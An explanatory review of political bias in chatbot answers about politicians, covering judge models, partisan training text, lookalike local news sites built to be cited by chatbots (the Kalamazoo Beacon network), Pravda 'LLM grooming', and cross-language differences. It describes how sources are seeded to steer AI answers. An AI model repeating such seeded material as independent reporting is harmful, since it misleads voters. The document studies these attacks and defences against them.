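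The results for individual chatbots are just as hard to reconcile. Gemini was near the progressive end in the descriptions that Buyl and colleagues collected, but it was the most balanced in the Post's test. Grok leaned left in the Post's test and right in Forum AI's. Both companies changed their models between tests, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement is due to the methods. Still, it is not safe to predict how a chatbot will describe a senator, let alone a mayor, from its answers about taxes.

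### When a low score is deserved

Hitler's −0.81 is the clearest example of a low score that hardly anyone would call unfair, but the same problem arises in less extreme cases. Kumar and colleagues compared Biden, Obama and Kennedy with Trump, Nixon and Bush, and many of the sentences concerned honesty and integrity. Nixon resigned over Watergate, so if a model rates a sentence about dishonesty as more plausible with his name in it, the rating may reflect what he did rather than bias.

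A favourability score mixes at least three things:

score = what the record warrants + slant + chance

Measuring slant requires an estimate of what the record warrants. Suppose a judge rates a chatbot's descriptions of Mayor X at an average of 0.45 on the scale from 0 to 1, and those of his predecessor at 0.70. X's lower score could reflect his record rather than slant against him. If historians wrote accounts of both men from the archives, and the same judge rated these at 0.30 and 0.70, the chatbot's descriptions would be 0.15 too favourable to X and in line with the record for his predecessor.

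None of the studies of named people described here subtracts such a reference. Wikipedia could serve as the reference for famous people, but any slant in Wikipedia would then count as neutral. For X, a reference may not exist until someone writes one.

Swapping the name in a sentence can legitimately change what the sentence means, even if every other word stays the same. "X has promised to deal with the opposition" is ordinary politics if X leads a party in Denmark and a threat if X is Stalin. Elbouanani and colleagues treat any change in the model's label as undesirable. That is right for a sentence that openly praises or criticises someone, but less convincing for an ambiguous one. Having people rate the same sentences with the same names would help. If their ratings of an ambiguous sentence changed as much as the model's, the model would be interpreting it as people do.

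### Judges with opinions of their own

The name-swapping results also matter for judge models, because a model that reads the same sentence more harshly when it contains Trump's name may do the same when it grades a description of him. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports a small test with 30 topics, in which models' sentiment ratings usually agreed less with the reference labels when the models were told to adopt a political role. This shows that a political leaning can distort grading, although the researchers imposed the leaning in this test.

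The best direct check is more reassuring. Abboud and colleagues hid the countries' names from their judge, Claude Opus 4.5, and had it grade the answers again, but its scores hardly changed. A second judge, GLM-4.7, gave scores 1.5 to 2.2 points higher but ranked the models almost identically and led to the same conclusion in 19 of 21 comparisons. So a judge model may be reliable for comparing chatbots even when its individual grades are not.

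Hiding the name works less well for famous people. A judge will identify the man who leaked secret files from the National Security Agency and fled to Russia, whatever name the text gives him. It will not identify an obscure mayor, so the method would be easier to use with local figures. The researchers should also hide the mayor's party, since a judge with no information about him may still have plenty about the party.

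Judge models may agree because they share a leaning, so their agreement does not prove they are accurate. Anthropic found that Claude and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness in 92 percent of cases, compared with 85 percent for human graders. Yet the two models sometimes applied different standards. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked. The gap between the two judges was largest for Llama 4, which had the lowest score.

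Human graders bring their own politics, but researchers can recruit them from both sides. Harrison (2025) describes a study by the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models. The Democrats' answers are stronger evidence because they had less reason to complain about such a slant. Still, even a mixed panel would not notice that an account of a public figure left out the person's trial unless someone had told the graders about it.

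### Fragile answers and home-made tests

Small changes of wording can alter a model's answer even when the meaning stays the same. *Beyond prompt brittleness* (2024) tested whether models' political answers stay consistent under such changes and found large differences between models. If the answers change, the score reflects word choice or the order of the options more than any political position. Elbouanani and colleagues, however, got similar overall patterns when they replaced the words "negative", "neutral" and "positive" with numbers. Averages over hundreds of sentences can be stable even if single answers are not, which is another reason to distrust a screenshot of one reply.

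OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote the standards, chose the questions and supplied the judge for tests of their own products. Anthropic reduced this conflict of interest by publishing its prompts and grading instructions, and its ranking put two competitors slightly ahead of Claude. OpenAI compared only its own models.

OpenAI states that it built the evaluation to train its models as well as to test them. Training may make the answers fairer, but a subtler risk is that it may reduce the five listed faults while leaving other kinds of slant. An account of X that omits the trial contains no charged language, personal opinion or refusal, so it could lose points only for one-sided coverage, and only if the judge knew that something was missing.

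### Testing accounts of local figures

A sound test would begin with local historians using archives to list the facts that a short account of each mayor or councillor needs. They would do this before anyone sees a chatbot's answer. If they worked from the web instead, they would miss the same facts the chatbot misses.

The politicians from each party should have held similar offices at similar times and have a similar number of pages written about them. They should also have comparable records, so that a mayor convicted of bribery is matched with a mayor from the other party convicted of the same crime.

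The questions should be ones that residents ask, such as "Who was X?", without a scale or a forced choice. Researchers would ask each question several times and in several wordings, and use the variation between answers as a baseline, as Abboud and colleagues did. Asking with web search on and off would help separate what the model has learned from what it draws from online sources. Researchers should also count refusals separately and break them down by party.

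Graders who don't know the mayor's party would then check each answer for the listed facts. Unlike a favourability score, this would reveal omissions. A check such as FActScore is also needed to catch false claims, because an answer can mention the trial and invent a second one. A panel with members from both parties could judge the wording.

A controlled experiment could show whether the party label itself matters. Researchers would give the chatbot a file of 20 facts about an invented mayor, including a bribery conviction, and ask for a 150-word account of the mayor. The file would name one party in half the trials and the other party in the rest. If the conviction appeared in 90 percent of the accounts under one label and 70 percent under the other, the mayor's record could not explain the difference, because it would be the same in both. The experiment would isolate the chatbot's own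 part in selecting facts, but it would not show what happens with real mayors, whose sources differ.

The test with real politicians would have to be fairly large. If a chatbot omitted the convictions of 30 percent of one party's mayors and 50 percent of the other's, researchers would need about 93 convicted mayors from each party for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Ten answers about the same mayor can't be counted as ten mayors, since the same missing newspaper report would affect every answer. Few countries have that many convicted mayors with well-kept records. Lesser failings, such as a road that cost twice its budget, are much more common, but the historians would have to agree in advance which of them belong in a 150-word account.

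## Partisan and promotional sources

Some of the slant in chatbot answers comes from sources with a stake in a politician's reputation, such as campaign sites, official biographies and partisan websites that look like local newspapers. Their text can reach an answer through pretraining or retrieval. For Mayor X, retrieval is probably the greater risk, because a few pages that barely affect a model's parameters may be all that a search for his name returns.

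### What partisan training text does to a model

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) tested whether models absorb the politics of their training text. They used RoBERTa and GPT-2, two small models that are now long out of date. They gathered left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news articles, as well as left-leaning, right-leaning and non-political Reddit discussions, and filtered out hateful text to avoid creating hateful models. They then continued pretraining a separate copy of each model on each of the six collections.

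Researchers gave language models the political compass test before and after training them on partisan text. The test has 62 statements and produces a social and an economic score, each between −10 and 10. The models generally shifted toward the political leaning of the text. In the clearest case, training on left-leaning Reddit discussions moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03, on the liberal side. Most shifts were much smaller. RoBERTa's social score changed by an average of 0.64 points after training on news articles and 1.60 points after training on Reddit discussions. Training for longer on more partisan text did not push the model to the extremes.

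The added text also affected how models classified claims by politicians. Feng and colleagues trained versions of RoBERTa to sort political statements into true and fake, using verdicts from PolitiFact. The false statements included Donald Trump's claim that crime was reaching record levels and Bernie Sanders' claim that people in Flint, Michigan, paid three times as much for poisoned water as he paid for clean water in Vermont. The original model classified both as fake. The versions trained on right-leaning text accepted Trump's claim, and those trained on left-leaning text accepted Sanders'. The researchers picked these examples, but in the overall results, too, each version was more likely to accept misinformation from media on its own side.

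This is good causal evidence, because the copies differed only in the text added. It is less clear how well it applies to current chatbots, because developers now train on far more text and then fine-tune the model, which can weaken or reverse what it learned earlier. The political compass test also has well-known faults, including vague statements and a focus on Western debates. Feng and colleagues did not ask any model to describe a person.

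A more extreme case is talkie, a model released in 2026 that its developers trained only on English text printed before 1931. They wanted to test whether a language model can predict events after its training text ends, but also offered it to the public as a chatbot "from 1930". Polay, Farr and Jack (2026), in *The Archive is Not a Toy*, asked it whether it would let a Black professor teach its child. It refused and said that Black and white people should be kept separate. In another answer, it described women as intellectually inferior to men.

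Polay and colleagues blame talkie's answers on the text chosen to train it. The corpus consists of books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions, and they believe that white, male and elite writers dominate it. It seems to contain no handwritten sources and nothing in other languages. Their article shows only a few answers and does not compare talkie with other models. Farr is also not a neutral critic, because she had raised concerns about the corpus with the developers before the release. Even so, no other source for the answers seems likely.

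Talkie has no access to anything historians have discovered since 1930, so it would have to describe a politician who died in 1925 entirely from what his contemporaries printed about him. Ordinary chatbots have also learned from later scholarship, at least about famous people. But a modern model may have learned about an obscure mayor of the 1910s almost entirely from digitised newspapers of his time, and if his friends owned the local paper, it may have learned their version of events.

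### Why a promotional page can outweigh a reliable one

When a chatbot searches the web, it often finds pages that disagree. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, examined which ones a model follows. They collected real web passages on 238 disputed questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave a model one passage that supported "yes" and one that supported "no", then had it answer from those two alone. A passage's win-rate is

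win-rate = answers that agree with the passage / all answers in which it competed

Suppose the question is "Was X a good mayor?" and the researchers pair the Mayor X Foundation's page with each of five critical passages. They would run each pairing in both orders, because order can affect the answer, for a total of ten trials. If the model answers "yes" in seven of them, the foundation's page has a win rate of 70 percent.

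Models tended to favor passages that closely matched the question. When Wan and colleagues added an opening line saying that the text was about the question, its win rate rose substantially. Adding scientific references or making the text sound more confident had little effect or lowered the win rate. A page titled "Was X a good mayor?" could therefore influence an answer more than a careful newspaper report on the court case, just because the page resembles the user's question.

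The models in that test came from 2023, and they also had a handicap. The researchers removed web addresses, dates and page headings, so a model could not tell a newspaper from a foundation except by the text itself. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested the effect of the publisher's name. They showed 13 freely available models two tables about an invented person, place or organisation that differed in a single fact, such as a date of birth. They then attributed each table to an invented source and measured the change in the model's answer:

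source preference = P(A with source names) − P(A without source names)

P(A) is the probability the model gives to the version in table A. If P(A) is 50 percent when no sources are named, and 70 percent when table A comes from the "Harwick Herald" and table B from an anonymous social media account, the preference for the newspaper is 20 percentage points.

All 13 models preferred information with a named source to information without one. They generally favored government bodies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media accounts. They also preferred high-circulation newspapers, and most slightly preferred a newspaper from the same place as the subject.

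This sounds sensible and is more encouraging than the 2024 result, but every newspaper in the test was fictional. The researchers made up the names by putting invented places into common patterns such as "The ___ Herald", and the models still gave these newspapers more weight than individuals. Anyone can register a website with such a name. Trusting government sources is also risky when the question is about a local figure. The town's website may count as an official source on X, even though the council has a street named after him and little reason to mention the trial.

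The models often abandoned these preferences when less credible sources repeated the same information. Schuster and colleagues reduced this effect by up to 79.2 percent with additional fine-tuning, while keeping at least 72.5 percent of the original preferences. Without such training, ten pages copied from X's official biography might outweigh one newspaper report. The test used multiple-choice questions and models of 3 to 72 billion parameters, so the leading commercial chatbots may behave differently.

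### Websites that imitate local newspapers

A partisan site that imitates a local news outlet benefits from several of these preferences at once. Its name sounds like a newspaper's and often includes a place, and its articles closely match what voters ask about a race. If it belongs to a network, other sites can repeat its claims.

These sites, which researchers call "pink slime" after a meat additive, are older than chatbots. The Markup's *Could this mysterious California news site influence the 2026 election?* describes Metric Media, a group that had created nearly 1,300 sites by 2020, with names such as the Ann Arbor Times. According to The New York Times, public relations firms and Republican operatives paid for articles that helped them. Democrats use the method too. The journalism magazine CJR (2024) linked a quasi-local news site promoting Democratic candidates to a liberal group that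 does not disclose its donors. Axios' *Dark money news outlets outpacing local daily newspapers* (2024) reports that NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news websites, had counted at least 1,265 such sites in the United States by June 2024, more than the country's 1,213 local daily newspapers.

Lookalike news sites usually don't publish outright falsehoods. The California Courier, for example, mixes items that read like rewritten press releases with stories that attack the state's Democrats. It has spent more than $80,000 on Facebook advertising since 2021. It does not disclose who owns it, but The Markup found apparent ties to a group of conservative donors. It shares its name with a 67-year-old newspaper for Armenian Americans, whose owner had never heard of the site.

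People find these sites hard to recognise. In an experiment by Kevin DeLuca, a political scientist at Yale, participants looked at real local news sites and at sites run by Metric Media. Some had a tip sheet of things to check, such as whether the site had a credible page about its mission, but even they did not strongly prefer the real sites.

### NewsGuard's audit of seven chatbots

On September 25, 2026, Politico published a NewsGuard audit of how often chatbots cite lookalike news sites. NewsGuard's analysts chose six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites and wrote questions about candidates and issues the sites had recently covered. They put the questions to seven chatbots and collected 24 answers from each, for a total of 168. The chatbots cited at least one of the sites in 81 answers, or 48.2 percent, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026).

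| Chatbot | Answers citing a lookalike | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17 of 24 | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 13 of 24 | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 13 of 24 | 54.2% |
| Claude | 12 of 24 | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 10 of 24 | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 9 of 24 | 37.5% |
| Grok | 7 of 24 | 29.2% |

In 7.7 percent of answers, the only source the chatbot named in the text was a lookalike, though other links might appear in a list at the end. Only one of the 168 answers mentioned that a cited site was partisan.

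Each chatbot gave 24 answers, so a single answer changes its rate by about four percentage points. Copilot, Perplexity and Claude are therefore practically tied. The larger gap between ChatGPT and Grok is unlikely to be due to chance.

NewsGuard chose subjects on which it knew lookalikes had published articles, so its 48.2 percent figure does not measure how often chatbots cite lookalikes across all election answers. If lookalikes had covered one race in ten, and chatbots cited them in half of their answers about those races and in none of the others, they would appear in only 5 percent of answers about all races. The higher figure is still the relevant one for a voter in a targeted district. Forum AI's larger study does not provide the overall share, because its 90 percent figure covers more than the choice of sources.

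The chatbots cited left-leaning lookalikes in 36.3 percent of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9 percent. The chatbots or their search tools may favour the left, but NewsGuard's analysts suggest the simpler explanation that the progressive sites post far more often, according to Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026). To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to study races in which both sides had published a similar number of comparable articles. If chatbots still cited one side three times as often, the number of articles could not be the reason.

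NewsGuard also has a financial interest in the problem. It sells a browser extension for $4.95 a month that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, and its own employees wrote the audit. But anyone can easily check the basic result by asking a chatbot about a race and looking at the links. NPR did something similar a month later.

The audit counted citations but did not measure how much the answers relied on the cited sites. A chatbot that cites a lookalike site might take only a polling date from it and everything else from the Associated Press, or it might copy the site's entire account of a candidate.

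### The Kalamazoo Beacon

NPR's test, published on October 30, 2026, shows more clearly how such a site can affect an answer. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) summarises the test. NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and said he had the "most detailed published affordability plan". Its source was the Kalamazoo Beacon, which claims to report on Kalamazoo and southwest Michigan. The site had published 16 stories, all about McCann.

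The Beacon is one of ten supposed local news sites that each promote one Democrat in a competitive House race. A second site for each candidate runs opinion articles urging people to vote for them. The security firm VisionHeight traced the ten news sites to a group of 37, which promote mostly Democrats but also some nonpartisan candidates, such as judges. Someone set up all 37 on September 15 and registered all but one within eight minutes. NPR could not find out who. The Democratic Party's committee for House races denied involvement, and one of the promoted candidates said she did not know who ran the sites.

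Whoever built the sites had chatbots in mind. The sites explicitly allow a long list of AI companies' crawlers, and many articles are written as questions and answers that closely match what a voter might type. Each site also has a plain-text file listing its articles for language models, which most websites lack.

NPR put 37 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's search engine on October 22 and 23. ChatGPT cited a network of websites in 19 answers, about half. Seventeen of these answers cited a site posing as a local news outlet, and the other two cited one of the network's statewide sites. Gemini never cited the network, though it declined to answer seven questions. The network's sites did not appear on the first page of Google's results or in its AI Overviews.

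The sites were only five weeks old when NPR ran the test, so ChatGPT almost certainly found them through search rather than pretraining. The difference between ChatGPT and Gemini therefore probably comes from their search systems. In early October, at least one of the sites had appeared on Google's first page, above Ballotpedia, a widely used reference site about American elections. Google said it had found a policy violation and taken "swift action". Gemini's clean result may be largely due to Google's earlier action against this network. In NewsGuard's audit, which covered other sites, Gemini cited lookalikes in 10 of 24 answers.

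NPR initially asked each question only once, and a chatbot's answers can change between attempts. After OpenAI responded to NPR's inquiries, NPR repeated one of the chatbot questions five times. ChatGPT cited the Beacon every time, but described McCann's plan as the most detailed in only some of the answers.

ChatGPT's statement about McCann may be true. Most of the sites publish openly partisan articles and link to sources such as congressional voting records. But a chatbot that ranks candidates by how much detail it can find will favour whoever has had the most pages written about them, and McCann had a whole website of articles that looked like independent reporting.

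Another site in the network, the Wolverine State Report, covered five Michigan city council candidates, and ChatGPT cited it for all five. Newspapers write many articles about a competitive House race but may write none about a council candidate, so a single promotional site can easily become the main source.

### Invented news stories and Grokipedia

Chatbots write some promotional pages. In February 2024 the campaign of Rochelle Bilal, the sheriff of Philadelphia, removed more than 30 favourable news stories from its website after The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that local news outlets could not find them in their archives. The campaign had attributed four to the Inquirer and the rest to three local broadcasters, with publication dates. *Philadelphia sheriff caught posting over 30 fake news stories generated by ChatGPT* (Dale and Swenson, 2024) reports that the campaign then admitted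 a consultant had used ChatGPT to generate the stories from talking points. The campaign maintained that they were based on real events.

Bilal had faced real criticism over her office's spending and the reported loss of hundreds of weapons, but anyone who searched for her record would have found a long list of stories that appeared to be praise from respected newsrooms. There is no evidence that a chatbot repeated these stories to voters. If one had found them, though, it could have cited the Inquirer for something the paper never published, and the Inquirer's name would have made the claim look reliable. Local journalists exposed the stories because they could check their own archives, and in a town whose newspaper has closed, the stories might have gone unnoticed.

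Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI launched in 2025, raises a related problem because Grok writes its articles. The Guardian reported in January 2026 that GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's newest model, had cited Grokipedia nine times in answers to more than a dozen questions. In one case, ChatGPT cited it while repeating details the newspaper had already debunked about the British historian Richard Evans' work as an expert witness against the Holocaust denier David Irving. ChatGPT did not cite Grokipedia when reporters asked about some notorious falsehoods that the encyclopedia had promoted.

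Nine citations from a small set of questions do not show how often this happens, and OpenAI has since replaced the model. Still, as in the other cases, the weak source appeared on less familiar subjects. A link to an encyclopedia also suggests that people have checked the article. If Grok invented a career for Mayor X and ChatGPT cited it, a reader comparing the two would find that they agreed.

### Deliberate seeding and data voids

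Researchers disagree about whether propagandists are deliberately filling the web with text for chatbots to repeat, a practice known as "LLM grooming". The best-known claim concerns Pravda, a Moscow-based network of websites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes a March 2025 report by NewsGuard, which said the network aims to influence chatbots rather than human readers. By NewsGuard's count, chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33 percent of answers. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that state-backed outlets imitate real media and optimise their pages for search engines, often mainly to get false claims into AI models.

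*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, found much lower rates and a different cause. On April 22, 2025, its researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok each of 13 questions four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 percent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 percent) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

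Whether the chatbots linked to Pravda depended heavily on the subject of the question. Of the 34 answers with Pravda links, 14 came from five questions taken from NewsGuard's report, and 20 came from five questions about very specific claims that only Pravda sites had covered. None came from the three questions about well-known false claims, which reputable media had widely debunked. The researchers conclude that chatbots cite Pravda mainly when there is a data void. They also criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions, not publishing the full set, and counting answers that mentioned a false claim only to flag it as disinformation.

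The researchers' evidence counts against the idea that Russian propaganda has broadly affected chatbots' answers, but it is weaker evidence about intent. A propagandist has little chance of outweighing every major news agency on a famous story, so a well-run campaign would also target subjects that nobody else covers. The same citation pattern could come from an accidental gap in coverage or from someone exploiting it, and the researchers acknowledge that people can create data voids artificially. The study was also small and could not fully rule out that the chatbots had invented some of the false answers.

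More recent results for foreign propaganda are fairly good. In an August 2026 test by NPR and NewsGuard, six chatbots debunked about three-quarters of 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. The testers asked each chatbot about each narrative twice, once neutrally and once as if it were true. When they asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot rejected the premise.

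NPR also found that chatbots left false narratives unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. The AI summaries above those results did worse than the links below them. Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives, but Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of those they covered. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the supposed failures still gave useful context.

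Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Fact-checking articles in the training data can greatly improve chatbots' answers, but fact-checkers rarely cover council candidates. Chatbots can therefore be good at resisting Russian propaganda and still be easily misled about a council candidate.

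A chatbot can debunk the false statement that Ukraine bombed the monastery, but it has little to debunk in the lookalikes' 16 mostly accurate articles about McCann's policies. The articles' slant lies in what they leave out and in who appears to have written them.

The two explanations fit together in the Michigan case. Local races had a gap in coverage, and somebody built websites for chatbots to use, aiming to fill it. Strong evidence now shows that this kind of seeding can influence answers through web search, at least for ChatGPT. There is much less evidence that anyone has changed what a leading model learns about a particular politician in pretraining.

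### Labels and filters

A chatbot could tell readers who is behind a source. ChatGPT cited the Kalamazoo Beacon like any newspaper, but it could have added that the site's owner is unknown and that all its stories are about McCann. Chatbots sometimes do this already. When asked about a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT pointed out that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. But only one of NewsGuard's 168 answers included such a disclosure, which suggests that chatbots rarely do this for lookalikes.

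Good labels depend on someone finding out who owns a site. In Alaska, the left-leaning Alaska Independent and the right-leaning Alaska Navigator both published stories about the 2026 Senate race. A local newspaper, the Juneau Independent, identified American Independent Media as the publisher of the first and the Republican-aligned group One Nation as the publisher of the second. A chatbot with access to that reporting could tell users who publishes each site. Where no such newspaper exists, the chatbot may have to label the owner as unknown, which is still useful to a voter.

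The wording and position of a label probably matter too. DeLuca gave people a tip sheet for judging the sites themselves, and it had little effect. A plain statement that a Republican or Democratic group runs the site would take readers less effort, although his experiment did not test one. The statement should also appear in the answer itself, because many people never open the links. NewsGuard's extension displays ratings inside the chatbot, but only for paying users, who are probably more careful about sources than most people.

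Filters go further by keeping a site out of the results. Google's action against the network in NPR's test suggests that this can work quickly once a company knows about the problem. But a fixed list of bad sites will always be out of date, because someone can register dozens of new ones in a few minutes. A search system could also look for warning signs, such as a site being a few weeks old, listing no owner and covering only one candidate. It would have to treat official campaign sites separately, because they also cover one candidate but do so openly.

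A chatbot that chooses its sources well in general can still choose badly in local politics when lookalikes have targeted a race. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* found that only 0.7 percent of the sources Perplexity cited in 2025 were non-credible, the best result of the assistants it compared. In NewsGuard's audit, Perplexity cited a lookalike in 54.2 percent of its answers. These figures do not contradict each other, because the first is a share of sources, the second is a share of answers, and the subjects were very different.

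Filtering by reliability can also have political effects. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* found that GPT models with search tended to cite left-leaning sources with high credibility ratings. If the ratings are fair, this may reflect where reliable reporting on those questions appears. But if the raters are stricter with conservative outlets, a filter based on their ratings would add slant while appearing to remove it. A company that uses such a filter should publish its criteria and check how many sources it excludes on each side.

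The drawbacks of filtering are greatest for obscure people. If ChatGPT had excluded the Wolverine State Report, it might have had very little to say about the five council candidates. Saying little would be better than promoting them under a false name, but a voter might have preferred to get the information with a clear label. Filters, like refusals, could also favour incumbents, because their town websites would remain in the results.

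For such cases, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* proposes that search engines display warnings about data voids and pass them on to chatbots. Some search engines already show these warnings, but inconsistently. A chatbot could then tell the resident that it found only four pages about Mayor X, and that his foundation and the town council wrote three of them. The resident would at least know that the account is one-sided.

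None of these measures can supply a missing source. If the reports of X's trial exist only on paper, putting the town's old newspapers online would probably improve the answer more than any label or filter, provided the chatbot's search can find them.

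## Differences between languages and between countries

Suppose Mayor X's town lies near a border and has two newspapers, one in the majority's language and one in the minority's. The majority-language paper depended on council advertising and gave the trial a few lines. The minority-language paper covered every day of the trial. A chatbot's answer about X might then describe the ring road when a resident asks in the majority language and the conviction when a neighbour asks in the minority language.

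One reason this can happen is the training text. A model learns from both papers, but a question in one language mainly brings up what the model learned from text in that language. Another reason is retrieval, because a chatbot that searches in the language of the question will mostly find pages in that language. Chatbots can also search across languages, which sometimes helps. Caulfield told NPR that for some conspiracy theories the only debunking was in Turkish, and the chatbot found it and summarised it for him in English.

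The last reason is fine-tuning, which may work better in some languages than in others. In *Assessing Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Rettenberger, Reischl and Schutera (2024) put 38 statements from a German voting-advice website to five models in German and English. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 took clear positions in German but answered "neutral" to almost everything in English. The researchers suggest that its developer may have added political safeguards, which evidently had much less effect in German. The statements were about policies rather than people, and the models are now old.

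### Romanian rulers in four languages

Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran (2025), in *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History*, tested 13 models on 14 disputed statements, which they had prepared with the help of a professional medievalist. They asked in Romanian, English, Hungarian and Russian. Four of the statements concern rulers:

- The early contributions of Nicolae Ceaușescu, the communist leader, to people's welfare were "irrefutable".
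- Michael the Brave, who united Wallachia, Transylvania and Moldavia under his rule in 1600, was pursuing a national goal.
- The cruelty of Vlad Țepeș, the medieval prince known as Vlad the Impaler, was pathological.
- The regime of Ion Antonescu, the wartime dictator, was responsible for the crimes of the Holocaust in Romania.

Each model answered in three formats: a single "yes" or "no", a number from 1 (strongly disagree) to 10 (strongly agree), and an essay of up to 500 words. A judge model rated the stance of each essay. The researchers ran everything four times with the same settings.

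| Language | Same yes/no answer in all four runs | Average spread of the 1–10 ratings (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Hungarian | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Romanian | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Russian | 0.81 | 0.70 |

A model that chose its answers by tossing a coin would give the same answer four times in a row in one case out of eight (0.125), so the models were far from random. A stability of 0.75 would result if each answer had about a 7 percent chance of differing from the model's usual one. More likely, the models answered consistently on most statements and almost at random on a few.

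The models agreed almost perfectly in all four languages that Antonescu's regime was responsible. On Ceaușescu, the Russian answers had an agreement score of only 0.15 with the overall consensus, about the score expected if 2 of the 13 models agreed. The score does not show whether the Russian answers were more favorable to him. Michael the Brave was among the subjects on which Romanian and Hungarian answers differed most.

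Cocu and colleagues attribute these differences to the national narratives in each language's training text, but they did not examine that text. Translation could also be a cause, since a Russian word slightly weaker than "irrefutable" could turn a "no" into a "yes". Models' answers were also often inconsistent between formats, such as a "yes" followed by a low number. A one-word answer about Vlad is therefore weak evidence of what a chatbot would write in his biography.

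### When the answer changes without the language changing

Because a chatbot's answers vary between runs, asking a question once in each language can show a difference that is due only to chance. Suppose a chatbot answers a question falsely 30 percent of the time in both English and Russian. If someone asks once in each language, there is a 42 percent chance (2 × 0.3 × 0.7) that one answer will be false and the other true.

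In *Stochastic lies*, Mykola Makhortykh and his co-authors audited how chatbots handled Russian disinformation about the war in Ukraine. In October 2023 they asked Perplexity, Google Bard and Bing Chat 28 questions, four times each, and compared the 336 answers with what three experts considered correct. Bard agreed fully with the experts in 73 percent of answers, Perplexity in 64 percent and Bing Chat in 56 percent. The same chatbot's accuracy on identical questions could vary by more than 50 percent between runs.

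The chatbots did well on the most notorious claims. All three rejected the idea that Nazis rule Ukraine and consistently argued against the claim that Ukraine had made up the Bucha massacre. They did worse on the number of Russian soldiers killed, with answers from 34,000 to 300,000. The experts accepted anything from 120,000 to 240,000, a range based partly on claims by the Ukrainian authorities, so some of the answers counted as wrong may reflect real uncertainty. Less than 1 percent of Perplexity's references were to openly pro-Kremlin sites, and about 13 percent were to Wikipedia, its most cited source. The researchers suggest that a chatbot may sometimes repeat a false claim from a reputable article without mentioning that the article debunks it.

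Makhortykh also presented an audit of chatbot answers about the Holocaust in Ukraine in a conference talk, which Bruns (2026) summarised in *Misinformation in Chatbot Responses about the Holocaust and Ukraine*. The audit used 333 prompts in English, Ukrainian and Russian in September 2023. ChatGPT and Bing's chatbot agreed with expert opinion less than half the time in every language, as did Bard in Russian. Accuracy was generally lower outside English. Bard was the most accurate in English and Ukrainian, but it added false details to more than half of its answers in all three languages, compared with under 20 percent for the others. Newer models will probably do better.

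### State media in the training text

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, provides the best evidence that training text causes chatbot answers to differ between languages. Five of its six studies trace this process in China.

The researchers began with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of training text, for documents that shared long sequences of words with these articles. They found more than 3.1 million, or 1.64 percent of the total, which is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share that matched ranged from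 about 3 to 24 percent, depending on the name or term. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so removing all of those sites would still leave most of the state's wording in the training text.

Companies do not publish their models' training data, so Waight and colleagues tested commercial models indirectly. They took 20-word phrases typical of state media, gave the models the first ten words and checked whether they could supply the rest. The models completed 3 to almost 10 percent of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web. Their training data therefore probably included state media text.

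To test the effect of such text, the researchers continued pretraining Llama 2, an open model that had seen little Chinese. They trained one copy on scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled media with similar subjects and dates, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. The other two sets of text had weaker effects. In one example, the original model called China an autocracy, while a copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles called it a democratic country.

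This experiment shows that state text can change a model's answers, but it probably exaggerates how much. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* notes that models are more sensitive to text they were trained on recently. A commercial model is trained on the same articles among trillions of other words.

The researchers therefore asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared unlabelled pairs of GPT-3.5 answers, translated into the same language, and chose the one more favourable to the Chinese government. They picked the answer to the Chinese question 75.3 percent of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they picked it about half the time, as expected by chance. A judge model picked the answer to the Chinese question 68.8 percent of the time for Claude Sonnet, 72.6 for GPT-3.5, 84.0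 for GPT-4o and 88.2 for Claude Opus. The pattern also held for real users' questions about Xi or the Communist Party.

As in other forced-choice tests, these percentages show how often the Chinese answer was more favourable, but not by how much.

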